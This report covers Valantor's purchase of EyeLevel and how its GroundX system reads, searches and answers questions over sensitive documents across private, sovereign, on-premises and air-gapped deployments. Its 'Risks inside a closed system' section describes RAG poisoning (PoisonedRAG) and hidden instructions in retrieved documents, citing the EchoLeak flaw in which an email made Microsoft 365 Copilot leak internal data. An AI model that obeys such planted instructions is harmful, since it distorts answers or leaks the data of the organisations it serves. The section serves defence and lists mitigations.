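# Valantor's purchase of EyeLevel: running AI on sensitive documents in private and air-gapped systems

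## The purchase, the two companies and the terms needed

Valantor, based in Denver, Colorado, sells artificial intelligence (AI) software and services to regulated industries. In July 2026 it bought EyeLevel, a small software firm whose main product, GroundX, answers people's questions about their own documents. It does this with a language model, an AI model that takes in text and writes text. EyeLevel aims GroundX at documents that ordinary software handles badly, such as contracts, claims files, forms and engineering drawings, where much of the meaning is in tables, layout and pictures. GroundX can run on the customer's own machines, including air-gapped ones, which have no network connection to outside systems. Organisations that are not allowed or not willing to send their files to an outside AI service can therefore use it.

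### The announcement

On 14 July Valantor (2026) announced the purchase in a press release and launched a platform called Enterprise Visual Intelligence. "Visual" refers to documents with visual content, not to surveillance footage or satellite pictures. Valantor says the platform combines EyeLevel's document technology with Valantor's own "operational expertise". The only software products in the announcement are GroundX and a new tool, GroundX Studio, so for now any assessment of the platform has to be based on GroundX.

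EyeLevel became a wholly owned subsidiary of Valantor but remains a separate company, so a customer should ask which of the two will sign the contract. Patrick McCamley is Valantor's chief executive, and EyeLevel co-founder Ben Fletcher is now its chief technology officer. AI Engineer's *EyeLevel.ai*, a conference-site profile last checked on 28 August 2026, adds that McCamley leads strategy and commercialisation. Valantor did not say who has run EyeLevel since Fletcher's appointment, or whether the other co-founders stayed.

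McCamley's pitch was that customers should not have to give up security to use AI: "Our mission is to bring AI to the data". This means running GroundX in a private cloud, on-premises in an organisation's own data centre, on "sovereign" infrastructure that keeps data under one country's control, or on an air-gapped network. In a trade-press report two days later, *Valantor buys EyeLevel to launch visual intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) named banking, insurance, energy, telecoms and construction as sectors with this need. Mitchell worked from the release and added no terms of the deal. Valantor also said that GroundX's users include an airline and a pet-healthcare company, and cited a partnership with the software company Red Hat.

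Valantor disclosed no price. Nor did it say whether it paid in cash or shares, or who financed the purchase.

### What is missing about Valantor

Searches for Valantor and for McCamley did not identify the company's owners or find any filings, any activity before 14 July 2026 or any announcement since. In the release, Valantor referred to a "growing portfolio of AI technologies and services" but named only EyeLevel's products. It gave no founding date, headcount or customers of its own from before the deal.

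None of this is evidence of anything improper, since a private American company has no general duty to publish its accounts or its shareholders. But a buyer that plans to run a supplier's software beside its most sensitive files will usually want to know who owns the supplier, whether it has the money to keep supporting the product, and what happens to the installation if the supplier fails. At present only Valantor can answer those questions about itself, so a buyer will have to ask it directly.

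Valantor can also be confused with Vantor, a different company that operates imaging satellites, sells maps and imagery to governments, and has more than 2,000 employees. A search for "Valantor" and "visual intelligence" can easily turn up Vantor, but nothing in the announcement connects the two.

### EyeLevel before the purchase

EyeLevel has a longer public record, though it is not entirely consistent. EyeLevel's *About us* describes a team that designed quantum computing chips at IBM Research, then built consumer products at IBM Watson, the company's AI business. The team later made a conversational forecasting service for The Weather Channel that reached two million people a day. The page lists three co-founders: Fletcher, who has a doctorate in physics and is responsible for technology; Neil Katz, responsible for business; and Olivier Katz, responsible for customers. Other sources support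 the weather connection. *EyeLevel.ai People*, on the recruitment site Wellfound, lists Fletcher as a product director at The Weather Company when IBM owned it, and Shoptalk's *Current Speakers* lists Neil Katz in executive roles at IBM, The Weather Channel and CBS News.

EyeLevel says its founders saw large language models coming in 2019, started the company, and understood from the outset that businesses would need tools between such models and their private data. DBTA's *Eyelevel.ai Unveils Conversational Marketing Platform*, an older, undated article in a database trade magazine, gives a different account. It covers the launch of the company's first product, which placed advertisements inside chatbots. At the time, EyeLevel had more than 45 customers and a network of over 1,700 chat applications that could show their promotions. It had come out of the winter 2018 class of SkyDeck, the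 University of California, Berkeley's start-up accelerator. Craft's *EyeLevel.ai*, a directory entry, also dates the founding to 2018 and lists a second name, Cashbot.ai.

The magazine piece is better evidence of what EyeLevel sold at the time, because it was written when the product launched. The company wrote its page later, after RAG (the technique behind GroundX, explained below) had become its business. The page also omits Ryan Begley, whom DBTA quoted as a co-founder. None of these sources gives a date for the change from advertising to documents. Valantor states that EyeLevel spent "more than five years" on document technology, which would put the start in mid-2021 or earlier. That is possible, but it rests on the company's word.

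EyeLevel's reported funding is small. DBTA reported a $2 million seed round led by Birchmere Ventures, whose founder, Ned Renzi, later appeared on EyeLevel's board, and Craft gives the same total. VCBacked's *EyeLevel.ai* puts total funding at $700,000, with the latest round in May 2024. That cannot be the full amount if the seed round closed as DBTA reported. Neither total is much of a guide to what Valantor paid.

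EyeLevel claimed more than 6,000 developers on its home page in June 2026, and AI Engineer repeats Valantor's figure of more than 7,000 in August. EyeLevel's wording covers people "testing, building and launching", so its count includes anyone who tried the product and does not show how many organisations pay for it or use it for real work.

According to Valantor, members of the founding team earned 21 patents "during their careers at IBM", in fields that include machine learning and document understanding. EyeLevel credits 21 patents to Fletcher alone and does not give their subjects. Both statements can be true, but neither includes patent numbers or claims that EyeLevel owns a patent. Employees of a company like IBM ordinarily assign their inventions to it, so IBM probably owns these patents, and they are evidence only about the founders' careers. A product directory, Cuspera's *Eyelevel.ai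 Overview*, describes GroundX as "backed by 21 patents". Taken literally, that phrase means EyeLevel's technology has legal protection, which no source here documents.

### GroundX Studio

Valantor introduced GroundX Studio together with the purchase. Valantor says the product gives developers "harness capabilities" that plug into AI development environments, so they can quickly build applications on company documents. It also says business users can set up workflows and applications without much custom programming. The announcement has no screenshots, price or technical requirements.

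As of November 2026, EyeLevel's *Welcome to GroundX* lists three ways to use the product: through an "Agent Harness", by direct calls from the customer's own code, or as an on-premises installation. The harness, described in EyeLevel's *GroundX Agent Harness*, is a package of instructions, reference material and checks that a developer installs into an AI agent, a program such as Claude Code or Codex that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. The developer can then ask the agent in ordinary words to load a folder of documents, search them, pull out particular fields and compare them with expected values, or assemble a report with a source for each answer. The package also covers planning for a self-hosted installation, including how much hardware an air-gapped one needs.

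This is probably what Valantor meant by "harness capabilities", but that is an inference, because neither documentation page mentions Studio or describes an application builder for business users.

Valantor promises that applications built this way stay inside the customer's existing infrastructure. That depends partly on how the agent connects to GroundX. It can use tools that EyeLevel hosts, after a browser sign-in, or call GroundX from code with an access key. An air-gapped network can't reach the hosted tools or any agent whose language model runs in its maker's cloud. A customer who wants the harness inside a closed network should therefore ask for a demonstration with both the agent and GroundX running there.

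### The "data comprehension gap"

Valantor wants to close what it calls the "data comprehension gap", the distance between what an organisation knows and what AI systems can "effectively access, understand and use". The phrase covers both documents that a model has no access to and documents that it has but misreads. McCamley and Fletcher, the company's two spokesmen, each described one of these failures. McCamley talked about information that models "can't see", and Fletcher about organisations that cannot trust the information their models are using. Mitchell's paraphrase of the definition omits the word "understand", and so leaves out misreading, the failure that GroundX's document reading is supposed to fix. Valantor offered no measurement of the gap, so the term is best taken as a label for a familiar problem.

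An invented case shows both failures. A home insurer keeps its policy booklet as a scanned PDF. One page has a table of deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays:

| Type of loss | Basic plan | Plus plan |
|---|---|---|
| Water damage* | $1,000 | $500 |
| Theft | $750 | $250 |

A footnote in small type under the table doubles the water-damage deductible for any home left empty for more than 30 days. An employee asks what a Plus customer pays towards water damage. The right answer is $500, or $1,000 if the home was empty that long.

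Suppose first that the employee asks a language model the question without giving it any documents. The model can use only what it retained from its training text, which presumably did not include an internal booklet. It may respond that the information is unavailable, or it may produce a plausible figure that resembles other insurers' policies. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the number is in a file it has never received.

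The employee could attach a single booklet to the question, but with a hundred thousand claims files, software has to find the right page first. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software splits each document in advance into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, and stores and retrieves each chunk as a unit. When a question comes in, it searches the chunks and puts the best matches in the language model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. People in the field call an answer "grounded" when it is supported by the supplied documents rather than by what the model learned in training. According to EyeLevel, GroundX works this way and returns source references with its results, so the employee can open the page and check.

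Customers choose the language model separately from GroundX. Red Hat's *Build Secure, Accurate RAG for Regulated Industries with GroundX on OpenShift* divides the work into three calls: ingest, search and completion. Ingest turns an uploaded file into stored, searchable content. GroundX handles ingest and search, and the customer's model writes the answer, so two organisations with the same documents and GroundX software can get answers of different quality if they use different models.

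Retrieval gives the model access to documents only if the search works. If the search misses the chunk with the deductibles, the model can't answer a question about them any better than it could without the booklet, even though the insurer has loaded every file it owns.

The misreading starts earlier, when the software takes in the file. A scanned page is a photograph, with no letters in it that a search could match. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of writing into text, and a plain OCR program might turn the insurer's table into this:

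*Basic plan Plus plan Water damage\* $1,000 $500 Theft $750 $250*

Every character is correct, but the columns are gone. A good language model can often still work out which figure belongs to which plan. This is harder if the text is split into chunks after the headings, because the retrieved passage then gives two amounts for water damage without naming the plans. The footnote may end up in another chunk that a search for "water damage Plus plan" doesn't retrieve. The employee could be told $1,000 for an occupied house, or $500 with no mention of empty houses. Both figures are in the insurer's booklet and both answers would cite it, so grounding alone does not ensure that an answer is right.

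EyeLevel's remedy is to analyse the page before splitting it up. On its home page in June 2026, EyeLevel described a vision model, trained on more than a million pages, that identifies layout regions, reading order, table boundaries, headers and footnotes. It also wrote there that most tools skip this step, without naming any.

Another tool for the same job is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text and writes text about them. From an image of the page, it could write "Plus plan, water damage: $500, doubled if the home is empty for more than 30 days". That text includes the relevant headings and exception, so it still makes sense when a search returns it alone. Vision-language models can also make mistakes, such as reading a blurred 5 as a 6 or putting a figure in the neighbouring column. If this happens during ingest, the software stores the error and supplies it for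 every later question about that table.

Fixing the two failures requires different purchases. An insurer whose rules forbid uploading the booklet needs software that runs on its own machines, however well an outside cloud service reads documents. But moving the software in-house does not recover a lost footnote. Valantor offers both in-house software and document reading under one name, though a customer may need only one of them.

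## Deciding where sensitive documents may be processed

GroundX can run in EyeLevel's own cloud, in a cloud the customer controls, in the customer's data centre or on a network with no outside connection. Greater isolation keeps more outsiders away from the documents, but it slows updates and rules out language models available only as online services. Few of the rules on sensitive data require complete isolation, and an isolated system can still leak information or give misleading answers.

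### Five places to run the software

In a managed cloud, the customer uploads files over the internet to machines run by the vendor, which read, store and search them. EyeLevel's *GroundX Hosting* lists encryption, automatic updates and a promise not to train models on customer data, but does not specify who holds the encryption keys. Those keys protect the stored copy, but GroundX has to read a file in plain text to index it, so whoever operates the machines could in principle see the contents at that moment.

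*Private cloud*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a private cloud as infrastructure for the exclusive use of one organisation. Another company may own, run and house it. EyeLevel uses the term "customer-cloud" and gives the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as examples. Those are public clouds, open to anyone who signs up, under the NIST definitions that InterPARES Trust reproduces. An installation in the customer's own Amazon account may therefore not satisfy a policy that requires a private cloud as NIST defines it, even though the customer controls the log-ins, can hold the keys and decides when to update GroundX.

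"Sovereign" describes who has power over the infrastructure, and a sovereign cloud can have many customers. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) grades a provider's sovereignty from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives. At level 2, EU law is enforceable but important foreign dependencies remain, and at level 4 the technology and its operation are under complete EU control. Graders check whether only the customer controls access to the encryption keys, whether a foreign authority could compel access, and whether Europeans can write and apply security patches without a foreign vendor. The Commission used the framework to award a €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

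Valantor's claim that GroundX runs on sovereign infrastructure is only about the machines. The customer would still depend on an American company for the software and its fixes.

On-premises means only that the machines are in the customer's data centre. They may still have an internet connection, send usage data to the vendor or accept remote support. They may also call a hosted language model, which is easy to overlook. If an on-premises GroundX gets its answers from an outside model, it sends that model the most relevant passages from the documents with every question.

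CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, defines an air gap in a glossary as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and where "any logical connection is not automated". In practice, a person has to carry data across. The definition doesn't mention radio links, and the mailing-list message *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a proposal to add "or wirelessly". NIST's *Glossary* has the same definition, but NIST warns readers not to treat the entries as "official" or "preferred".

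Suppliers use "air gap" more loosely than CISA does. IBM's *What is an air gap?* describes physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and rates the logical and cloud types as easier to keep up to date but less secure. A network separated from the internet only by software settings would not meet CISA's definition. A buyer who needs a physical gap should write that definition into the contract, with the wireless clause.

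The table gives the usual arrangement in each setting, though a contract can change many of the entries.

| Setting | Who can reach the data | Who holds the keys | Who updates GroundX | Which models can write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed cloud | Customer's users; vendor's operators | Often the vendor | Vendor, automatically | Hosted or customer-run |
| Private cloud | Customer's users and administrators; possibly the cloud operator | Customer, if it chooses | Customer | Hosted or installed |
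| Sovereign infrastructure | As above, with operators under the chosen jurisdiction | Customer, at the stricter levels | Customer or a local operator | Installed, or hosted in the same jurisdiction |
| On-premises | Customer's staff; vendor during remote support | Customer | Customer, by download | Hosted or installed |
| Air-gapped | People with access to the closed network | Customer | Customer, by manual transfer | Installed only |

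Customers can lose access to a hosted model even if their documents stay secret. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. It had no way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a law firm's commentary. The government lifted the order on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return a day later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

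A GroundX customer that used one of those models would have kept its documents and search but gone nearly three weeks without generated answers. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer with a tested backup could have switched. A model installed on the customer's own machines would have kept working.

### What the rules require

The US health-privacy rules, known as HIPAA, cover health insurers, among others. They generally do not cover motor or liability insurers, although those companies also hold many medical reports. *Cloud Computing*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), permits a health plan to use any type of cloud, even one with servers abroad. The plan must analyse the risks and sign a "business associate agreement", a contract that limits what the provider may do with the records and obliges it to protect them. HHS requires the agreement even if the provider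 stores only encrypted records and has no key, because the provider still receives and maintains them. HHS also warns that encryption alone is not enough protection, because it does not stop malware from corrupting data or keep the data available in an emergency.

HIPAA requires contracts and controls, and leaves the degree of isolation to the risk analysis. It gives customers no right to audit a provider, so a health plan that wants that right has to negotiate it.

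EyeLevel lets prospective customers test their documents in its cloud for free, but a health plan that uploaded real claims without the agreement, even for a trial, would break the rules. HHS reached a settlement with one organisation that had put the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without such an agreement. A plan can avoid the problem by testing with invented files, or with real files after removing all identifying details as HIPAA prescribes.

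In the EU, Article 44 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits transfers of personal data to countries outside the bloc only under set conditions (reproduced in CNPD's *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*). According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, the first step is to check whether the European Commission has made an "adequacy decision", a finding that the country protects personal data well enough. Without one, an organisation can rely on Article 46, which requires "appropriate safeguards" and rights and remedies that the people concerned can enforce (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*).

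The adequacy decision for the United States rests on the Data Privacy Framework. The EU's highest court struck down both of the framework's predecessors over American surveillance, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. A lower EU court upheld the current version in September 2025, but the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed the following month. EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) records his request to annul the adequacy decision. A European customer that uses an American cloud under this framework should check the state of the appeal and have an Article 46 contract ready.

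Running GroundX on machines in Europe avoids the transfer only while all the data stays there. A call to a model in the United States would be a transfer, and an American support engineer who logs in remotely can cause one too.

Banks and insurers in the EU are also subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which deals with dependence on technology suppliers. It requires written contracts that state where the supplier will process data. For important functions, it also requires audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. According to Mondaq, EU supervisors named the first "critical" technology providers under the act in November 2025. DORA does not require firms to isolate their systems, and an insurer that does so still needs to know how it would operate without the vendor.

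A stricter set of rules is on its way for European governments. In June 2026 the Commission proposed the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), with four assurance levels for the cloud services that public bodies buy:

- Level 1 requires a provider established in the EU, with its infrastructure and the customer's data there.
- Level 2 adds that staff must be in the EU, and that a foreign owner must have no means of reading the data or interrupting the service.
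- Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled providers, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's country, and requires staff to be EU citizens.
- Level 4 drops that exception and bars foreign control over how the software develops.

Mondaq reports the Commission's working assumption that about 70% of public-sector work would fall under level 1, a fifth under level 2 and 1% under level 4. American-controlled providers have trouble meeting the upper levels because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from them wherever they store it. Even level 4, whose criteria concern ownership, people and software, doesn't require an air gap.

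If the proposal passed unchanged, a cloud provider that built GroundX into a level 2 or 3 service would have to block any remote feature that could disrupt the service, submit the security-relevant parts to a source-code audit, and document how it would migrate if the vendor failed. At level 4, EyeLevel's control over GroundX's development would probably disqualify GroundX. The criteria address cloud providers, so it is less clear how they would apply to a customer that installs GroundX for itself on a certified cloud. A migration plan is a good idea for any customer because little is public about Valantor's finances.

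Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act, and Mondaq considers adoption before 2027 unlikely. For now, the act's main duties don't apply to private companies. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that "essential entities" under an existing EU cybersecurity law could carry out similar risk assessments, and that the Commission could later make these compulsory in some sectors.

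Classified information comes closest to requiring true isolation. Governments generally keep it on separate, accredited networks, and the accrediting authority decides which software may run there. Export controls depend instead on who sees the data. Under US rules for military technology, showing a controlled drawing to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the same American office. An air gap doesn't prevent this kind of export if the foreign colleague has an account on the closed network.

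### Risks inside a closed system

A colleague with an account may be able to search documents they aren't allowed to open. In a shared drive, folder permissions keep a claims handler out of the personnel files. Once software has copied the claims and personnel files into one searchable collection, an innocent question about sick leave could bring up a named employee's medical note. The search has to apply each user's permissions before it selects any passages, because the model will already have used the text once it has written an answer. It must also pick up changes to those permissions, so that someone who loses access to a folder on Monday can't still search its contents on Tuesday.

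EyeLevel describes GroundX as "built on Kubernetes with RBAC", or role-based access control. Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines, and its role controls govern who may administer those machines, not which employee may retrieve which document. EyeLevel may also provide document-level permissions, but that phrase does not establish it. A buyer can check by restricting a file to one test account and trying to retrieve it from another.

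False documents are harder to keep out than intruders because the organisation brings them in itself. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2025) added five false texts per target question to collections of millions of texts and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Those were laboratory tests on general-knowledge questions, so the rate for an insurer's files could be quite different. But the size of the collection gave little protection, since search retrieves whatever best matches the question. The main defence is to control which documents count as authoritative. An insurer can keep its approved policy booklets in one collection and papers from claimants in another, record who supplied each file, and answer questions about cover only from the approved set. It also needs a way to remove a bad file along with everything the software derived from it.

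A document can also contain instructions to the model. The model receives the employee's question and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish commands from quoted material. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed such a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers at the security firm Aim had found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. A single incoming email could cause the assistant to send internal data to an outsider without the recipient clicking anything.

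An air gap would have blocked that theft because the data would have had no way out, but it would not stop a hidden instruction from distorting a summary or, if the model can operate other software, changing a record. No filter catches every such instruction, so it is safer to limit what the model can do if it follows one. A system that only answers questions doesn't need permission to edit files or approve payments. If an agent needs those permissions, a person should confirm each consequential step.

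Logs can contain text copied from sensitive documents, which is easy to overlook. Engineers want logs to include the question, the retrieved passages and the reply so they can investigate wrong answers, and in a medical setting all of these may name patients. People without access to the claims files may still have access to the monitoring system. Under the Commission's proposed act, customer data can include records of how people used the service, and the evidence listed for auditors includes where the provider stores its logs. The usual protections are to record document numbers instead of text, delete entries on a schedule and give the logs the same access limits as the files.

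Sensitive data is most likely to leave an air-gapped system when something breaks and the vendor asks for diagnostic files. NIST's *logical perimeter* uses "air gap" to mean the point where an authorised person reviews what leaves a system. An authorised person should review every diagnostic file in the same way before it is sent to the vendor.

Late security patches are the one risk on this list that isolation makes worse. EyeLevel's managed cloud updates itself, while a closed installation changes only when someone brings in new software by hand. HHS tells cloud providers to consider the danger of unpatched administrative tools, and air-gapped systems face that danger too. An older article in Communications of the ACM argues that cutting the network cable creates new routes, such as laptops and USB drives, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. The article is about industrial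 control systems, but a document system also needs a steady supply of new material from outside.

Known flaws may also be getting easier to find. In the demonstration behind the June order against Anthropic, Fable 5 identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and Anthropic found that other publicly available models could do the same.

A customer can reduce the delay in patching by setting a schedule in advance, with a faster procedure for serious flaws. The customer also needs a software bill of materials, a list of every component and its version, which the proposed EU act would require for level 2 and above. Without that list, staff at a closed site may not know that a newly announced flaw affects their software. The transfer procedure for an offline installation includes scanning and checking each delivery.

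### A case: medical claims files

Suppose an American health insurer wants to let its 250 claims handlers query the medical files behind each claim. About 3,000 new documents arrive every day, mostly by electronic transfer, and half of the handlers work from home. The insurer is choosing between a private cloud and an air-gapped system.

HIPAA permits either a private cloud or an air-gapped system. The air gap would protect better against an outside attacker and would not involve a cloud operator. But staff would have to carry each day's documents across by hand, because with an automatic nightly feed the system would no longer be air-gapped by CISA's definition. With one transfer each evening, a hospital report that arrived at nine in the morning would not be searchable until the next day. Handlers could use the system only from terminals on the closed network, so they could not work from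 home, and they would have to retype answers into the claims system. Some would probably keep their own copies of files to save time, and those copies would be less secure than the private cloud.

The risk that a handler sees a neighbour's or colleague's diagnosis is the same in both designs. The risk from a falsified report is also the same, because claimants and clinics supply the documents in either case.

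The private cloud is the better choice for this insurer, under certain conditions. The insurer needs business associate agreements with the cloud operator and any other company that handles the records, including EyeLevel if its engineers could see patient data during support. The insurer should hold the encryption keys and block GroundX from opening connections to the internet. The language model should run inside the same environment. If it runs elsewhere, the model's provider also needs an agreement, because it will receive passages from the files with every question. Permissions should match those in the claims system, so that handlers can search only the claims assigned to them.

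The insurer would need an air-gapped system if it also handled claims for a defence agency whose contract required one. It could put only those files on a small air-gapped installation and leave the rest in the private cloud, but it would then have to maintain two systems. An air gap would also suit an archive of closed claims that a few analysts consult in one office, because almost no data would need to move in or out.

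## How GroundX reads documents and finds answers

GroundX does most of its work while ingesting documents, before anyone asks a question. A wrong answer can start during ingest, in the search, or in the language model's reply.

### One page through ingest

The insurer's page of deductibles might also include a paragraph above the table and a flow chart below it. The paragraph gives 1 January 2026 as the date the amounts take effect. The flow chart shows staff how to handle a water claim. If the home was empty for more than 30 days, they send an inspector. Otherwise, they send one only when the repair estimate is above $5,000, and they settle smaller claims from photographs.

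GroundX starts with a vision model that draws boxes around the text, tables and figures. EyeLevel fine-tuned this model, meaning it trained an existing model further for the task. Sources differ on how much training data it used. In a conference talk, *EyeLevel Launch*, Fletcher (2024) said "millions of documents", while EyeLevel's *GroundX for RAG* gives nearly a million pages.

A plain OCR program may return every word on the page in one stream, with the first box of the flow chart right after the theft deductible. If the vision model draws its box around the table too tightly, it leaves out the footnote about empty homes, and an employee who asks about a home left empty for six weeks could get the answer $500 instead of $1,000.

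GroundX then processes each box according to its type. EyeLevel's current guide to this stage, *GroundX Ingest for Parsing*, lists OCR as one of the steps. GroundX keeps the raw text of paragraphs and tables, but it flattens the tables, which loses their columns. The raw text for figures is usually empty, so what GroundX can later find about the flow chart depends on a model's description of it.

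A misread digit at this point becomes a wrong amount in an otherwise normal answer. A missed label in a figure can make the documents seem not to cover the subject. EyeLevel engineer Warfield (2024) reports a possible case of a missed label in *World's Most Accurate RAG?*, which compares GroundX with two other systems. One chart listed telecoms companies under "Open Data", but the answer produced with GroundX was that the excerpts did not explicitly mention them. Warfield did not establish whether the description of the chart left out the label or the search missed the description.

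A vision-language model describes a table or figure twice, once in JSON, a format of labelled values that other software can read, and once in ordinary prose. EyeLevel demonstrates this with a Walmart flow chart about packaging tests. The JSON lists each box, the boxes it leads to and the answer on each arrow. The published part of the prose is vaguer, because it ends with two possible test protocols, ISTA 6A and ISTA 3B, but omits which answers lead to each.

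In the JSON, items that ship as less-than-truckload freight go to test 6A and all other items go to test 3B. These may be reversed, because ISTA, which writes the tests, designed 3B for less-than-truckload freight. Confirming this would require Walmart's original chart. If two arrows were swapped in the insurer's flow chart, claims handlers would use photographs to settle claims that need an inspector.

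Plain OCR doesn't record the arrows, so it can't swap them. It would output the words from the boxes and some unattached "yes" and "no" labels, and the language model would have to guess how they fit together. In what looks like a similar failure in Warfield's comparison, the rival system LlamaIndex was asked for the cost of capital for private equity funds and gave a figure that seems to come from another part of the correct diagram.

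GroundX combines the results into what EyeLevel calls a semantic object. *EyeLevel Launch*, the AI Engineer conference's written account of Fletcher's talk, lists four parts. The right-hand column below shows what they might contain for the insurer's table.

| Part | Purpose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Keep what the page contained | Basic plan Plus plan Water damage* $1,000 $500 … |
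| Generated metadata | Keep the context of the document | Home policy booklet 2026, section "What you pay" |
| Search version | Match likely questions | Plus plan deductible, water damage, burst pipe, empty home |
| Answer version | Give the language model clear text | On the Plus plan, the customer pays the first $500 of a water-damage claim, or $1,000 if the home was empty for more than 30 days. |

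The metadata matters when documents resemble each other. If the insurer also keeps its 2025 booklet, the two tables may differ by a single number. A chunk of plain OCR text might not include the year, so an employee could get the figure for the wrong year.

EyeLevel's current field list includes fields that correspond to the original text, the metadata and the answer version, but none for a separate search version. GroundX may still store a search version where customers can't see it, or EyeLevel may have dropped it since the talk.

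In a last pass, GroundX compares each object with its neighbours and with a summary of the whole document. This pass could add the date in the paragraph above to the table's description. But if the summary wrongly says the booklet covers rented homes, the pass can carry that mistake into the description of every table. GroundX can also return the summary with each search result.

EyeLevel's *Search Tutorial* includes a sample of the rewritten text, taken from a table in a Californian report on commuting. The raw text is a run of column headings and separators. In the rewritten version, 81,737 of 3,202,761 Bay Area workers, or 2.55%, walked ten or more minutes a day in 2008–2010. The percentage is correct for those two counts, and the sentence makes sense without the table. The sample question is how many workers walk to work, but the table counts only those who walk for at least ten minutes.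 The rewrite keeps that condition, which a shorter one could easily have lost, so a careful model can include it in the answer.

Customers can inspect the stored analysis of a document, which EyeLevel calls X-Ray. It contains the raw text, the descriptions and the position of each object on the page. If an answer about the deductibles is wrong, an engineer can compare the page image with the raw text and then with the rewritten text to find where the error occurred.

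### From a question to a ranked list

GroundX uses its own internal language model to rewrite any query of more than 30 words as keywords. Suppose a claims handler types, "A customer on the Plus plan went abroad for six weeks and came home to a burst pipe. How much of the repair bill does the customer have to pay before the policy pays the rest?" This query has 36 words, and GroundX might rewrite it as "Plus plan water damage deductible home empty six weeks".

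Rewriting the question helps if the booklet never uses the words "burst pipe", but it does harm if it drops "six weeks", because the search is then less likely to favour passages about empty homes. GroundX limits the harm by using the original question to reorder the results, but reordering can't bring back a passage the search didn't find.

According to EyeLevel's *API Concepts*, the current documentation, the search itself runs in OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, and combines keyword matching with vector matching. Keyword matching rewards passages that contain the words of the query. OpenSearch's default formula for this, as AWS notes, is BM25. In its usual form, a passage's score is a sum over the query's words:

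score = Σ IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / M))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and M is the average length of all passages. The settings k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 passages, a word found in 900 of them, such as "insurance", gets a weight of about 0.11. "Deductible", found in 40, gets 3.21, about thirty times as much. Repeating a word helps less and less: in a passage of average length, five occurrences count 1.8 times as much as one. EyeLevel uses a custom configuration of OpenSearch, so the settings in GroundX may differ.

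Keyword matching is good at policy numbers, part codes and names, where only the exact string will do. It fails when the question and the document use different words for the same thing. Embeddings cover that gap. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, also called a vector, and places texts of similar meaning in similar directions. One that EyeLevel used for the rival systems in its tests produces 1,536 numbers per passage. The usual measure of closeness for text, according to Splunk's *How To Choose a Vector Database Architecture*, is cosine similarity:

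cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on their directions. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how this can go wrong. The handler's question has the embedding (3, 4), and the booklet has three candidate passages.

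| Passage | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Reranker score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus plan customers who come home to a burst pipe must report it within 48 hours. | (4, 4) | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| On the Plus plan, the customer pays the first $500 of a water-damage claim, or $1,000 if the home was empty for more than 30 days. | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| On the Plus plan, the customer pays the first $250 of a theft claim. | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

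For the water-damage passage, the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The reporting rule scores 0.99 because, like the question, it mentions a burst pipe and coming home. Ranking by similarity alone therefore puts the reporting rule first, even though it contains no amounts.

A reranker corrects the order of the retrieved passages. The embedding model processed each passage before anyone had asked the question, but the reranker processes the question and a passage together and scores how well the passage answers the question. This is slower, so it is practical only for a shortlist. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Improve search and RAG quality with ranking API*, an explanation of why the sky is blue scores 0.98 and a poem about the sky's colour scores 0.64.

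GroundX combines the reranker's score with the score from the first search. EyeLevel doesn't publish the formula, so the table uses a plain average, which ranks the deductible first. In this example, the deductible would rank first with any reranker weight above about 5%. GroundX's real scores use a different scale and aren't percentages. The top result in EyeLevel's sample scores 357, and the default minimum is 10.

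Warfield blames similarity search for a real failure of this kind. When asked "What is the branch rate in Belgium?", LlamaIndex and a system built from LangChain and Pinecone both replied that the information was missing, although a table in the documents gave the answer, 25%. Warfield thinks they probably retrieved other passages about tax. That is plausible, but the three systems also read the documents differently, so a badly parsed table could have caused the failure.

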